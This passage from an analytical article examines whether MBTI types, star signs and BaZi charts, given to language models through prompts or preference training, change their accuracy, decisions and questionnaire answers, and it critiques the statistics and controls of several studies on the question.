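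In every model, scores varied more across personas than across paraphrases. The largest gap between the best and worst persona was 38.56 percentage points, for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. An "asexual person" scored highest and a "person with fascism ideology" scored lowest. GPT-4 had the smallest overall gap, at 4.58 points.

Some of these effects were consistent across models. The atheist persona was among the ten most accurate on TruthfulQA in all seven models, perhaps because the test includes questions about superstitions and the models associate atheists with scepticism. On MMLU, personas with more education scored higher on average. A label can therefore change accuracy if it implies something about what the character knows or believes. "INTP" may have a little of this effect, since INTPs have a reputation for being logical, but it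 implies far less about knowledge than "uneducated person" does.

### The effect of a detail that should not matter

If a type label doesn't help a model answer a question, the closest comparison may be with plainly irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 names and six colours, in prompts such as "Your favorite color is green," on nine open models and 27 tasks in maths, reasoning and factual knowledge. In the worst case, one of these details lowered a model's score by almost 30 percentage points.

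That figure is an extreme by design. For each task, the researchers took the lowest score in a group of irrelevant personas and subtracted the baseline:

robustness = min over p of (accuracy with persona p − accuracy with no persona)

With the worst name or colour in the prompt, accuracy differed significantly from the baseline in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and on which of the two the prompt contained. The figure would be zero for a model that ignored irrelevant details.

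Taking the worst of several scores makes a significant result more likely even if none of the details matters. If each of the 12 names has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly worse by luck, and the names are independent, at least one will do so in 26% of tasks (1 − 0.975¹²). For six colours, it's 14%. Luck could therefore explain the lowest rates, but 59% is far too high. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found a significant average loss in a regression that used all the names and colours.

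Larger models were not significantly more robust to irrelevant persona attributes. Telling a model that these attributes should not affect its answers helped only the largest models, those with at least 70 billion parameters, and tended to make smaller ones worse.

A fall in accuracy after "You are an INFP" is weak evidence about what the model associates with INFPs, since giving it a favourite colour might have lowered accuracy too. The SPACE figures have this problem because Liu and colleagues compared their prompts with ones that had no added text. A better experiment would use a comparison prompt with an equally long instruction about something irrelevant and the same reminder about format, then test whether Thinking and Feeling still lowered the scores.

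### Choosing a type for each task

The main evidence on the other side comes from programming. In *Personality-Guided Code Generation Using Large Language Models* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o read each problem, chose the MBTI type best suited to it and wrote a description of that personality for the task. Another model then wrote the program as a programmer of that type. The program passed only if it gave the right output on every test.

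This raised the pass rate in 23 of 28 combinations of seven models and four sets of problems. Eleven of the gains exceeded five percentage points, and the largest was 12.9. The researchers averaged three runs of each model on each set, so the gains are hard to dismiss as luck.

But a second experiment suggests that the types themselves were not responsible. Guo and colleagues had one of the models, Qwen-Long, solve the same 427 problems under a single type, and repeated this for each of the 16 types.

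| Prompt for Qwen-Long | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No personality | 68.4% |
| Best single type (ISFP) | 68.4% |
| INTJ | 66.6% |
| Worst single type (ENTP) | 65.7% |
| Type and description chosen for each problem | 80.8% |

No single type beat the ordinary prompt. All 16 were within 2.7 points of each other, a difference of about 12 problems. The ranking doesn't fit the stereotypes. ISFP, stereotyped as the artist, did slightly better than INTJ, the type GPT-4o chose for most problems in two of the four sets.

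Guo and colleagues credit the improvement to diversity, meaning that different problems need different personalities. They note that INTJ and ISTJ each solved some problems that the other missed, amounting to 4.5% of all problems in each case. However, two runs of the same type would also solve slightly different problems. Even choosing the right one of these two types for every problem would give only 62.1 + 4.5 + 4.5 = 71.1%, well short of 80.8%, although a perfect choice among all 16 could do better.

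Diversity also doesn't explain the results on APPS, the hardest set. GPT-4o chose INTJ for 90.6% of those problems, yet four of the seven models still improved by at least five points.

A simpler explanation is that the descriptions themselves helped. GPT-4o wrote each one after reading the problem, so describing a careful programmer who checks unusual inputs could give a hint about that problem. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder V2, generally the strongest models without a persona, gained least on average, at 1.2 and 0.6 points. That would make sense if the weaker models were benefiting from GPT-4o's better understanding of the problems, although Guo and colleagues suggest instead that strong models have less room to improve.

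*Principled Personas* provides some support for the idea that tailoring matters more than personality. Accuracy rose by a small but significant amount on average when another model wrote an expert persona to suit each question, such as an expert in Minoan civilisation. Fixed experts, such as "an expert in history", had no significant effect. None of these personas had a personality type. The most informative test of Guo and colleagues' method would therefore compare it with descriptions that GPT-4o writes for each problem without mentioning personality.

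### Would a team of mixed types do better?

A team of different types might be more accurate than a single type, even if no type is more accurate than another. Guo and colleagues cite research on human programmers that links teams of mixed personalities to better software. Their own experiment doesn't test this idea, because it used only one personality per problem.

A mixed team has an advantage if its members make different mistakes. Suppose that three agents each answer 70% of questions correctly and the team takes a majority vote. If they always make the same mistakes, the team also scores 70%. If their mistakes are independent, it scores

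0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

But personas can also make each agent less accurate. If each agent's accuracy falls to 65%, a drop about as large as the largest loss in SPACE, the same calculation gives 71.8%. That removes most of the benefit, even if the personas make the agents' mistakes completely independent. In the programming test, INTJ and ISTJ were far from independent, since they either both solved or both failed 91% of the problems.

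In MBTI-in-Thoughts, a team of agents can vote separately, discuss the task in a shared record, or make private notes before that discussion. Besta and colleagues report that the private notes improved cooperation and the quality of reasoning. This finding is about the procedure, which agents with no personality type could also follow.

A developer can also vary the mistakes more easily by sampling several answers from one model at a higher temperature, giving the agents different parts of the problem to check, or using models from different companies. To show that mixed types are worth having, an experiment would need to compare them with teams of the same size that vary in one of these ways. Neither Guo and colleagues' coding results nor the finding about private reflection comes from such a comparison, so neither is evidence that personality is a particularly good source of variety.

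## Do star signs work as personas too?

Star signs probably work as personas when the prompt spells out their traits, but the evidence is much thinner than for the MBTI. No controlled experiment appears to have tested a bare instruction such as "Answer as a Scorpio". The nearest evidence comes from two hobby projects and from tests of how well models interpret BaZi charts.

Researchers also can't usefully compare a star-sign persona with real people, as they could with a Big Five persona. They could check whether an "agreeable" model behaved like agreeable people, but Chopik found almost no link between sign and personality. A model that imitated real Scorpios perfectly would therefore look almost the same as one that imitated real Libras, so a Scorpio persona can only succeed by matching the traditional picture of a Scorpio.

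### Twelve zodiac agents on one model

In January 2026 the developer Batür Yılmaz published a program with twelve AI agents, one for each star sign. All twelve ran on the same model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and answered the same yes/no moral dilemmas. Yılmaz, who does not believe in astrology, offered the program as a game to play with friends.

Yılmaz, writing as arbayi, explained in *AI Agents with Zodiac Personalities* that the agents had traits "commonly attributed to zodiac signs". The project therefore tests twelve character descriptions rather than the names of the signs. If a description calls someone fiercely loyal and the dilemma is about reporting a friend, the description nearly settles the answer, and writing "Libra" above it might not change that answer.

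The reviewer in hapticpaper's *Show HN* (2026) liked the method more than the astrology. The reviewer argued that because the model stays the same and only the description varies, readers can see where the characters "predictably shift decisions" on matters such as loyalty, risk and conflict. Keeping the model fixed is certainly right, but a shift has to happen more than once before anyone can call it predictable.

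Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, raised this problem when Yılmaz posted the project on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. In the copy of the thread on frontpage, Branwen objects that the twelve agents mostly agreed with each other, which suggests mode collapse, a model's habit of giving much the same answer whatever variation it is asked for. Branwen adds that some of the remaining disagreement was probably random, since Yılmaz did not mention asking each agent many times.

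*Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Branwen's website, traces the habit to the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Training on human preferences favours the kinds of answer people rate highly, and as a side effect the model's answers become less varied. For example, it is hard to get some models to write poetry that doesn't rhyme. The open models that tested as the same MBTI type under all 16 prompts may be another example.

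However, agreement isn't always a sign of mode collapse. Twelve very different people would probably all agree to break a window to rescue a child, so a unanimous answer may only mean that the dilemma was easy. A yes or no also hides differences in reasoning. In the Ultimatum Game, the selfish and generous personas gave different reasons for the same choice. A better test would use dilemmas that are known to divide people.

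### How many answers would it take?

The random part of the objection is easy to put into numbers. Suppose the model says yes to a dilemma 70% of the time, whatever its sign. The chance that twelve single answers are all yes is

0.7¹² ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4%, and the chance that all twelve are no is negligible. On average, three or four signs will say no. Anyone who knows the zodiac could then explain why those particular signs refused, even though the signs had no effect at all.

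Even if a model almost always gives the same answer, random variation will sometimes make a star sign seem to have its own personality. If the model answers yes 95% of the time regardless of sign, at least one of the twelve signs will get a different answer in 46% of runs. In about a third of runs, exactly one sign will, and that is especially easy to mistake for a personality.

The simplest check is to ask the Scorpio agent the same question twelve times. If its answers vary as much as the answers from agents with the twelve different signs, there is no reason to think the signs caused the variation.

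Measuring the size of a difference takes more answers. If two signs say yes at true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed from each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| True yes rates of the two signs | Answers needed from each sign |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | about 17 |
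| 50% and 70% | about 90 |
| 60% and 70% | about 350 |

These figures are for two signs chosen in advance. Twelve signs make 66 pairs, and testing them all at the 5% level should produce about three false alarms. A simple correction for 66 tests raises the middle figure from 90 to about 200 answers per sign, or 2,400 per dilemma for all twelve signs. Each answer is one word, so a program can collect that many without much work.

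Setting the temperature close to zero would remove most of the randomness but would not solve the problem. Signs that produce a yes 51% and 99% of the time would then look identical, while signs at 49% and 51% would look like opposites. The MBTI has the same problem with people who score near the middle.

The experiment would also need a baseline, such as the reworded neutral prompts that Luz de Araujo and Roth used. Their tests included questions about beliefs and values, and the answers to those too varied more between personas than between rewordings. Some zodiac descriptions would therefore probably shift some moral judgements, but this doesn't show which of Yılmaz's results were real.

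### Zodiac animals that review code

Another hobby project suggests that the character matters less than the rest of the prompt. Arora's *zodiac-skills* describes twelve sets of instructions for Anthropic's Claude, each named after an animal of the Chinese zodiac and meant to correct one bad habit. Under the Monkey instructions, Claude attacks a plan from nine named angles, such as imagining a hundred times as many users, and may not use the same angle twice. It must end each finding with a yes or no, and it must state where it looked before claiming that a safeguard is missing.

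Sidharth Arora spent weeks on the Monkey's personality and found that it "Didn't change the output at all", but the working rules did. Early versions of the Monkey wrongly reported that a photo editor had no security practices. Such false claims nearly disappeared once the rules required the Monkey to state where it had looked.

This is one developer's impression, without blind scoring or published repeats. Arora compared the finished animals with a detailed ordinary prompt on the same document. The animals found ten things that the ordinary prompt missed, and the ordinary prompt found five that the animals missed. But the animals had both characters and rules, and Arora didn't test the Monkey's rules without its character, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. A character also has little to add to code review, and the same character might matter more in a story.

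### From a birth date to a persona prompt

The most ambitious work on birth-date personas is the BaZi program that Zheng and colleagues built at MirrorAI. Fixed rules turn the birth details into eight symbols, and the balance of the five elements determines the personality traits. A language model then interprets the chart with traditional methods, such as the Ten Gods, which are the possible relations between the day's stem and the other symbols. Separate modules apply the interpretation to each area of life, so an ambitious character may act differently in a quarrel than when offered a chance to make money. The finished persona prompt combines lasting traits with temporary states.

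Only the first step is mechanical. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the chart of Google co-founder Sergey Brin to one traditional pattern, and GPT-5 mini assigned it to another. The two readings led to opposite conclusions about which elements were favourable and where Brin's luck was heading. So one birth date can produce quite different characters, depending on which model interprets it.

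To test the system, Zheng and colleagues made a quiz called Celebrity 50, with 488 multiple-choice questions about the lives of 50 well-known people from 29 countries. The model receives someone's birth details and has to pick, for example, the person's likely occupation from four options. As a control, they also gave each person someone else's birthday. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The "plain" models received the BaZi information without the later steps of interpretation.

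| Model | Plain, real birthday | Plain, wrong birthday | Full system, real birthday | Full system, wrong birthday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.3 | 42.5 | 51.2 | 40.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.2 | 42.1 | 47.1 | 35.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34.0 | 34.8 | 55.3 | 30.0 |

The researchers report improvements of 30.3% to 62.6% relative to the plain scores of DeepSeek and GPT-5 mini. In percentage points, those two models gained about 12 and 21, while Gemini gained only 5. Giving the plain models written BaZi rules made little difference.

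The full system lost 11 to 25 points with the wrong birthday. Losses that large over 488 questions are very unlikely to be noise. Zheng and colleagues conclude that their system is "truly leveraging BaZi theory".

### Why did the right birthday help?

In the control, the full system lost its advantage when given the wrong birthday, so longer prompts and extra reasoning steps can't be the only reasons it did better. Gemini and GPT-5 mini did worse with a detailed description based on the wrong chart than with none, presumably because the description led them away from the most plausible answer.

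So the real birthdays carried some useful information, but the model may not have needed BaZi to use it. These people are famous, and their birth dates are widely published online. A model given a date, hour, gender and city may be able to identify the person and draw on their biography. A swapped birthday would then point to the wrong person or to nobody, which would explain the drop in score.

The plain models did no worse with the wrong birthday, which is some evidence against this. But the researchers say they replaced only the BaZi features in that control, so it isn't clear whether the plain models still had the real date. The full system also had more chance to identify someone, because it reasoned about each person at length. Asking the models to name the person would have been a simple check.

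The questions are another weak point. Alibaba's Qwen model collected the biographies and wrote the questions, which the researchers acknowledge may have introduced errors. They then removed any question that seemed beyond what BaZi could reasonably predict. Dropping questions about exact sums of money is harmless, but the remaining questions would favour BaZi if anyone judged what it could predict while looking at the charts and the answers. The researchers don't report whether anyone did this.

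Questions about unknown people avoid the problem of fame. In *BaziQA-Benchmark*, Chen and Liu (2026) took 200 questions about 40 people from an annual contest for fortune-tellers and removed the people's names. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 32.1% and 36.7%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Chen and Liu consider this result far better than chance and put the odds against luck at more than ten million to one. They seem to have counted repeated answers to the same question as separate evidence. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 32.1% is about 64 right answers out of 200 questions, where guessing would average 50. That gap is 2.3 standard deviations, and guessing would produce a score that high about once in a hundred tries.

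The 25% expected from random guessing is probably the wrong comparison anyway. The plain models in Celebrity 50 scored 35% to 42% when given somebody else's birthday, so a model can evidently beat random guessing by choosing the most plausible option. Chen and Liu also asked all five questions about a person in one conversation, where a question about a divorce would reveal that the person had married. Models could therefore get scores like these even if a birth chart contained no information about a person's life. Making the models follow a practitioner's order of reasoning helped in some subjects and hurt in others.

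The MirrorAI system's contest result is harder to dismiss. The system correctly answered 60% of the questions from the 2024 fortune-tellers' championship, which would have tied for third place. If that set had 40 questions, like each yearly set in Chen and Liu's data, the system got 24 right, whereas guessing would average 10. The organisers had put contest material online in 2024, before the system's reasoning model was released, so the answers may have been in the model's training text. Zheng and colleagues reported no wrong-birthday control for the contest, where it would have been most informative.

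### Knowing what a chart is supposed to mean

A game developer can base a character on a BaZi chart if the model can describe the personality the tradition attaches to it, whether or not the chart predicts anything. Newer models can do this fairly well. In *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules*, Li and Huang (2026) tested six recent models, including Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, on 1,454 questions about BaZi rules and 1,038 about particular charts. The models scored 71% to 86% on the rules and 52% to 62% on the charts.

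Averaged over the six models, accuracy on the chart questions was 76% for personality but only 37% for career and 38% for family relations. All the models also did better on questions about how to interpret a rule than on questions about an event recorded in the source. Turning on extended reasoning improved two DeepSeek models' scores on the rules by 7 and 12 points, but changed their scores on the charts by −4 and +1.

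This is roughly what we would expect if BaZi works as a shared vocabulary rather than a source of facts. Books on BaZi largely agree about what a yin metal person is like, so a model can learn the answer, but reasoning about the chart can't reveal someone's job. However, Li and Huang built their answer key with a language model and did not have experts check all of it, and they don't claim that the answers are true of real people. They also didn't swap the charts, so some of the personality questions may have been easy to guess.

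Zheng and colleagues set out to make virtual characters more lifelike, but they scored their system on guessing the biographies of real people, so none of the BaZi tests measured how lifelike the characters were. A character can be vivid and consistent without resembling anyone born on the same day. To find out whether BaZi makes better characters, they would need to compare its personas with equally detailed ones made up by a writer or a random generator.

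### The star signs in The Sims

People can also see a star sign's influence where it has none. Don Hopkins, a programmer on The Sims, a computer game about running a household of simulated people, told a story about this in 2017 and repeated it in the thread about Yılmaz's agents. During development, some of the designers wanted to invent new signs for the characters because the traditional ones carried so many associations. Will Wright, the game's creator, preferred the traditional signs because he wanted players to bring their own ideas about each one.

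Wright gave every sign a typical set of scores on the game's personality traits, which included neatness, playfulness and niceness. When a player set a character's traits, the game displayed the sign with the smallest distance

d = √Σ(xᵢ − sᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the character's score on trait i and sᵢ is the sign's. The sign was only a label on the screen, and no code used it to control behaviour. The testers nevertheless reported as a bug that the signs affected the characters too strongly, and asked for the effect to be toned down.

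Hopkins attributes this entirely to the testers' imagination, which may be a little unfair. The game chose each character's sign to fit its personality, and personality did affect behaviour, so characters with the same sign would have tended to behave alike. The testers could have noticed a real pattern and mistaken its cause. The story is also a recollection from about twenty years later, with no count of how many testers complained. Still, the testers were confident that the signs had an effect, though the programmers knew they hadn't written one.

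In the thread, Hopkins compares this with Branwen's objection that the agents' answers hardly differ and the audience supplies the personalities. A language model, unlike the game, does receive the sign or its description, so it could be responding to it. But someone who reads an answer labelled "Scorpio" is in the same position as the testers, and the Barnum effect makes it easy to see a match between the answer and the sign.

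An experimenter could avoid this problem by collecting one reply from each of the twelve agents, removing any mention of the signs, and asking a reader to match the replies to the signs. A reader who guesses will get one right on average, and four or more right only about 2% of the time. To measure the testers' mistake directly, the experimenter could take several replies from the same agent, print a different sign above each, and ask readers how well each reply suits the sign above it. If readers rate the false signs as highly as the true one, they are reading the personality into the replies because of the labels.

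## Does training a type into a model go deeper than prompting it?

Training can give a small model habits that persist even when it is prompted to do the opposite, but those habits may be narrower than the personality type they are named after. A persona prompt has no effect once it is removed, whereas training changes the model's parameters, so the tendency is present in every conversation. The result is less obvious when a prompt conflicts with the training, for instance when a user tells a model trained towards Feeling to decide by logic.

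### How preference training works

Each example in preference training consists of an instruction and two answers, one of them marked as preferred. For example, the instruction might be "My colleague missed a deadline. What should I do?"

- **Thinking answer:** "Find out what caused the delay, set a new date, and agree what happens if she misses that one too."
- **Feeling answer:** "Ask her privately how she's coping. She may be embarrassed, and it will be easier to catch up if she knows you're on her side."

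A developer who wants a Feeling model marks the second answer as preferred. Swapping the marks gives the training data for a Thinking model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, then works as follows:

1. Keep an unchanged copy of the original model for comparison.
2. Calculate how probable each answer is under the model in training and under the copy.
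3. Adjust the parameters so that the preferred answer gains on the rejected one.
4. Repeat this for thousands of pairs.

The training tries to reduce a quantity called the loss, which for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(w) / p₀(w)) − log(p(l) / p₀(l))])

Here w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one, p is an answer's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the copy, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and training makes the Feeling answer twice as likely and the Thinking answer half as likely. The bracket becomes log 4, σ becomes 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22. The loss depends only on the relative change, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability shrinks by a larger factor.

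The setting β controls how much the model has to change. At β = 0.1, a common choice, the ratio between the two answers would have to change by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million, to reach the same loss. Liu and colleagues used β = 1 in their SPACE experiments, so training could succeed while the model stayed fairly close to the original.

### Where the Thinking and Feeling answers came from

The training data came from an earlier project by Cui, Lv and colleagues (2023), *Machine Mindset*. They started with Alpaca, a public collection of instructions for training chatbots. For each instruction, ChatGPT chose the MBTI letter pair that fitted it best and then wrote two answers, one for each letter. The split was very uneven, with sensing–intuition getting the most instructions and extraversion–introversion the fewest.

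ChatGPT wrote all of these answers to imitate how Thinking or Feeling people would respond, so a model trained on them learns ChatGPT's portrayal of the type.

Cui and colleagues trained a model for each of the 16 types in English and Chinese. To make an INFP, they first trained a model to imitate the I, N, F and P answers, then to imitate questions and answers in which the speaker describes an INFP personality as its own. Finally, they applied direct preference optimization (DPO). The training produced a small add-on to the model's parameters, which a developer could swap for another to turn an INFP into an INTJ.

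Cui and colleagues report that the models tested as their intended types, and argue that training gives a more stable personality than prompting. But a model trained to describe itself as an INFP should pass a questionnaire about being one, and they treat the questionnaire results only as a reference point. Liu and colleagues left out the self-descriptions and trained only on the answers to ordinary instructions, which makes their questionnaire a somewhat better check.

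### Prompts changed the questionnaire more than training did

Liu and colleagues used 12,159 pairs to train a Thinking version and a Feeling version of each of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They compared these versions with the original models, both with and without a Thinking or Feeling prompt, and also tested the trained versions under each prompt. They always took the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the differences.

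The questionnaire had 46 questions about Thinking and Feeling. The table gives the percentage of Feeling answers.

| Model | Original | Trained Thinking | Prompted Thinking | Trained Feeling | Prompted Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.0 | 39.1 | 8.7 | 82.6 | 93.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39.1 | 30.4 | 6.5 | 54.3 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.8 | 41.3 | 2.2 | 56.5 | 95.7 |

Training the fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, changed its questionnaire result from 43.5% to 39.1% or 58.7%, but there is no prompted result for comparison.

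Every shift was in the intended direction, and the prompts had the larger effect each time. For Qwen2.5 7B, training towards Thinking reduced Feeling answers from 22 to 19, while the Thinking prompt reduced them to one. Judged by this table alone, prompting works much better than training.

### Training had large effects on some tasks

The same modest training changed some of the models' other answers a great deal. In one task, a model reads a question and an indirect reply, such as "I'd rather just go to bed" in response to an invitation, and decides whether the reply means yes, no or "it depends", or is unclear. In another, the model receives a film recommendation during a conversation and can accept it, reject it or ask for more information. The figures are percentages for the original, Thinking and Feeling versions, in that order.

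| Model | Replies judged unclear | Requests for more information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.9 / 2.7 / 72.4 | 21.0 / 5.9 / 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9 / 10.7 / 68.4 | 36.1 / 20.2 / 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89.3 / 87.9 / 93.2 | 86.6 / 81.5 / 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 / 63.6 / 67.1 | 64.7 / 64.7 / 68.1 |

The effects were very large in the Llama models and small in the Qwen models. With 32,602 replies, even the small differences in the first column are statistically significant. The film task had only 119 conversations, and the gap between Thinking and Feeling was not significant for Qwen2.5 7B.

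Most of the replies did have a clear meaning, so the Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B's caution lowered its accuracy. It interpreted 23.6% of them correctly, compared with 58.5% for the original and 70.5% for the Thinking version. Yet training left the models' scores on standard science, reading and maths tests almost unchanged. The Feeling version had evidently kept most of its general ability but become much less likely to commit to an interpretation.

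The Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B did better than the other versions at judging whether a speaker believed a statement to be true. It was right 55.0% of the time, against 48.0% for the original and 45.6% for the Thinking version. For Llama 3.1 8B, Feeling training raised "uncertain" judgments on this task from 79% to 96%, but it also made the model add explanations when the instructions asked for a single word. Liu and colleagues found 75 passages on which all three versions followed the format. The original was uncertain about 36 of them and the Feeling version about 37, so much of the apparent increase may depend on the format.

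The training also affected decisions. In a task with two slot machines, the model gets one past result from one machine and three from the other, then picks a machine. The Thinking version of Llama 3.2 3B chose the machine with only one result 84.2% of the time and the Feeling version 31.3%. The Thinking version chose it significantly more often in all four models. Llama's Thinking version also accepted 39.0% of travel proposals and its Feeling version 18.8%, but the other three models showed no significant difference on that task.

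The effect on bargaining depended on the model and the task. In one task, the models had up to three moves to respond to an offer below the asking price. The Feeling version of Qwen2.5 3B walked away in 48.2% of these negotiations, compared with 7.4% for the original and 0.3% for the Thinking version. The other three models almost never walked away, whatever their training. In a smaller test with fixed offers from a buyer, the Feeling version of Llama 3.1 8B walked away more often than the Thinking version by 26 percentage points, and the gap for Qwen2.5 3B was 19 points. The other two models showed no difference.

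This is nearly the reverse of what Han and colleagues found with prompts, which transformed the models' self-reports and hardly touched their behaviour.

### When the prompt asks for the opposite

On the questionnaire, an opposing prompt almost erased the effect of the training. The version of Llama 3.2 3B trained as a Feeling type gave 82.6% Feeling answers without a type prompt and 10.9% with a Thinking prompt. The original model gave 8.7% with the Thinking prompt, so the training made a difference of about two points under that prompt, and for Qwen2.5 7B it made no difference.

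The tasks gave more varied results. Both cases below concern the Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B. In the lottery task, the model chooses between two gambles.

| Version of Llama 3.2 3B | Chose the less familiar machine | Chose the lottery with the more variable payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.3% | 54.5% |
| Trained Feeling | 31.3% | 69.7% |
| Original with Thinking prompt | 78.6% | 22.9% |
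| Trained Feeling with Thinking prompt | 66.3% | 24.4% |

Liu and colleagues call the machine result "retained" because training lowered the figure from 74.3% to 31.3% and the Thinking prompt raised it only to 66.3%. They call the lottery result "reversed" because training raised the figure above 54.5% and the prompt then lowered it well below that.

Both models in the last two rows received the same instruction, so the difference between those rows is the effect of training under the prompt. For the machines it is 12.3 points, compared with 43.0 without a prompt, so a little under a third of the effect remained. For the lotteries it is 1.5 points, compared with 15.3, or about a tenth. Both effects were in the same direction as without the prompt.

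The difference between Thinking and Feeling also explains little of the lottery reversal. A Feeling prompt lowered the original model's choice of the more variable lottery to 23.0%, almost the same rate as with the Thinking prompt. Something the two prompts share, perhaps the instruction to follow the required format, must have caused the drop.

### How impressive is 73.9%?

Liu and colleagues made 138 comparisons like these and classified 102, or 73.9%, as retained. They conclude that prompts "do not consistently override" a model's underlying preferences.

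The researchers count a result as retained if the trained model, with and without the opposing prompt, falls on the same side of the unprompted original. The size of the effect does not matter, so a training effect that shrinks from 40 points to one is still retained. They acknowledge that a tendency can keep its direction while becoming much weaker.

Their rule also counts a result as retained if it did not shift at all. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, chose the faster of two travel routes every time, regardless of training or prompt, which added two retained results. In 26 of the 102 retained cases, either the training or the training combined with the prompt did not change the figure. Excluding those 26 cases, 76 of 112 comparisons (68%) were retained.

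If the direction of those 112 had been random, about 56 would have counted as retained. Adding the 26 automatic cases gives 82 out of 138, or 59%, which is a fairer baseline for the 73.9% than zero or even 50%.

If the 112 comparisons were independent, 76 would be almost four standard deviations above the 56 expected by chance. They aren't independent, because they come from only eight models, each trained once, and some of the tasks overlap heavily. One bargaining task uses 2,334 opening offers, and another counts the first response to 2,272 of the same offers, so the same behaviour enters the total twice. Liu and colleagues sensibly didn't apply a significance test to the retention rate.

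A better comparison gives a stronger result than the paper's own. If the original and the trained model both receive the opposing prompt, any remaining difference comes from the training. In about 100 comparisons, training had some effect both with and without the prompt, and the direction was the same in about nine out of ten. These comparisons are no more independent than the earlier ones, but so much agreement would be hard to explain by chance. In these models, the effect of training persisted under opposing prompts, though it was usually weaker.

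### Did the models learn Thinking, or something simpler?

Training can give a model a persistent habit without giving it a personality. The most striking results for Llama 3.2 3B concern whether the model commits or hesitates. MBTI theory doesn't define Feeling as hesitation, and it associates keeping one's options open with Perceiving (P).

Liu and colleagues also trained three of the models on the other letter pairs. The results for Llama 3.2 3B look remarkably alike.

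| Training | Replies judged unclear | Requests for more information |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking / Feeling | 2.7% / 72.4% | 5.9% / 74.8% |
| Extraversion / Introversion | 5.6% / 78.5% | 17.6% / 89.9% |
| Sensing / Intuition | 2.3% / 53.5% | 1.7% / 95.0% |
| Judging / Perceiving | 21.9% / 41.2% | 5.0% / 100.0% |

In every pair, one letter made the model decisive and the other made it hesitant. The two Qwen models showed the same pattern, usually with smaller gaps. The exception was Qwen2.5 3B, which labelled 47.1% of replies unclear after Judging training and 94.8% after Perceiving training, although about a third of the Judging version's answers were unreadable. If Feeling, Introversion, Intuition and Perceiving all lead a model to ask more questions, the training probably taught it something the four sets of answers share. ChatGPT may have made one answer in each pair direct and practical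 and the other reflective and open-ended.

*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same association. In its scoring guide for a moral dilemma, a Thinking response "provides a decisive answer based on a logical principle", while a Feeling one "may refuse to provide a simple answer". A model could therefore score as Thinking just by being decisive. The guide can't have influenced the Machine Mindset data, which came earlier, but ChatGPT may well have had the same stereotype.

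Another test gives little sign that Thinking training made the models more logical. Liu and colleagues offered them pairs of gambles, then repeated the offers with the average payoff of each gamble written out. The Thinking version of Llama 3.1 8B changed 82.5% of its choices and the Feeling version changed 50.0%, but the original model changed all of its choices, so both kinds of training made it less responsive to the averages. In the other three models, Thinking training made no significant difference. Someone who had reasoned logically from the start would not need the averages written out, so it isn't clear whether a Thinking preference should make a model change its choices more or less often.

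An even simpler possibility is that some of the decisions may reflect a preference for the letter A or B. In the machine task, the less familiar machine is labelled A and the other B, and the lotteries are also labelled A and B. The figures show how often the original, Thinking and Feeling versions chose A.

| Model | Chose machine A | Chose lottery A |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.3% / 84.2% / 31.3% | 41.6% / 61.7% / 8.6% |
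| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% / 37.8% / 3.4% | 44.3% / 51.5% / 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.0% / 57.5% / 40.0% | 26.1% / 33.4% / 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.0% / 37.5% / 30.6% | 13.7% / 17.1% / 11.1% |

Thinking training moved all four models towards option A in both tasks, and Feeling training moved them all towards option B. The Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B chose lottery B more than nine times in ten. These shifts may reflect the content of the options, but a trained bias towards one letter would produce the same figures, including the "retained" machine result. Liu and colleagues swapped the order of the options in some of their smaller tests, but they don't mention doing so in these two tasks. Repeating both tasks with the labels swapped would be an easy way to tell which explanation is right.

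Hesitation and a preference for B don't explain everything, however. Three of the models also judged the tone of financial text, film reviews and news, and the Feeling versions gave more positive labels than the Thinking versions in all nine comparisons. In the financial set, Llama 3.2 3B labelled 17.1% of the texts positive after Thinking training and 53.6% after Feeling training. Warmth, at least, is part of the popular image of Feeling, so the training may have taught several habits at once, some closer to the type than others.

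The prompting results give some further support for a real link between Feeling and unclear readings. In all four models, the Feeling prompt produced more "unclear" readings than the Thinking prompt, the same contrast that training produced. The prompts contain no example answers, so the models must already have associated Feeling with less definite judgments. But both prompts produced fewer unclear readings than no prompt, while Feeling training produced more. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share of unclear readings was 23.9% with no prompt, 5.8% with the Feeling prompt and 72.4% after Feeling training, so it is hard to say that the prompt and the training give the model the same preference.

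Two control experiments could separate the effect of the type from the effect of the style. Researchers could train a model on pairs that differ only in decisiveness, with nothing about values or logic, and see whether the model reproduces the Feeling results. They could also match the Thinking and Feeling answers for length, tone and number of questions before training, and see how much of the effect remains.

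### Training on how people write

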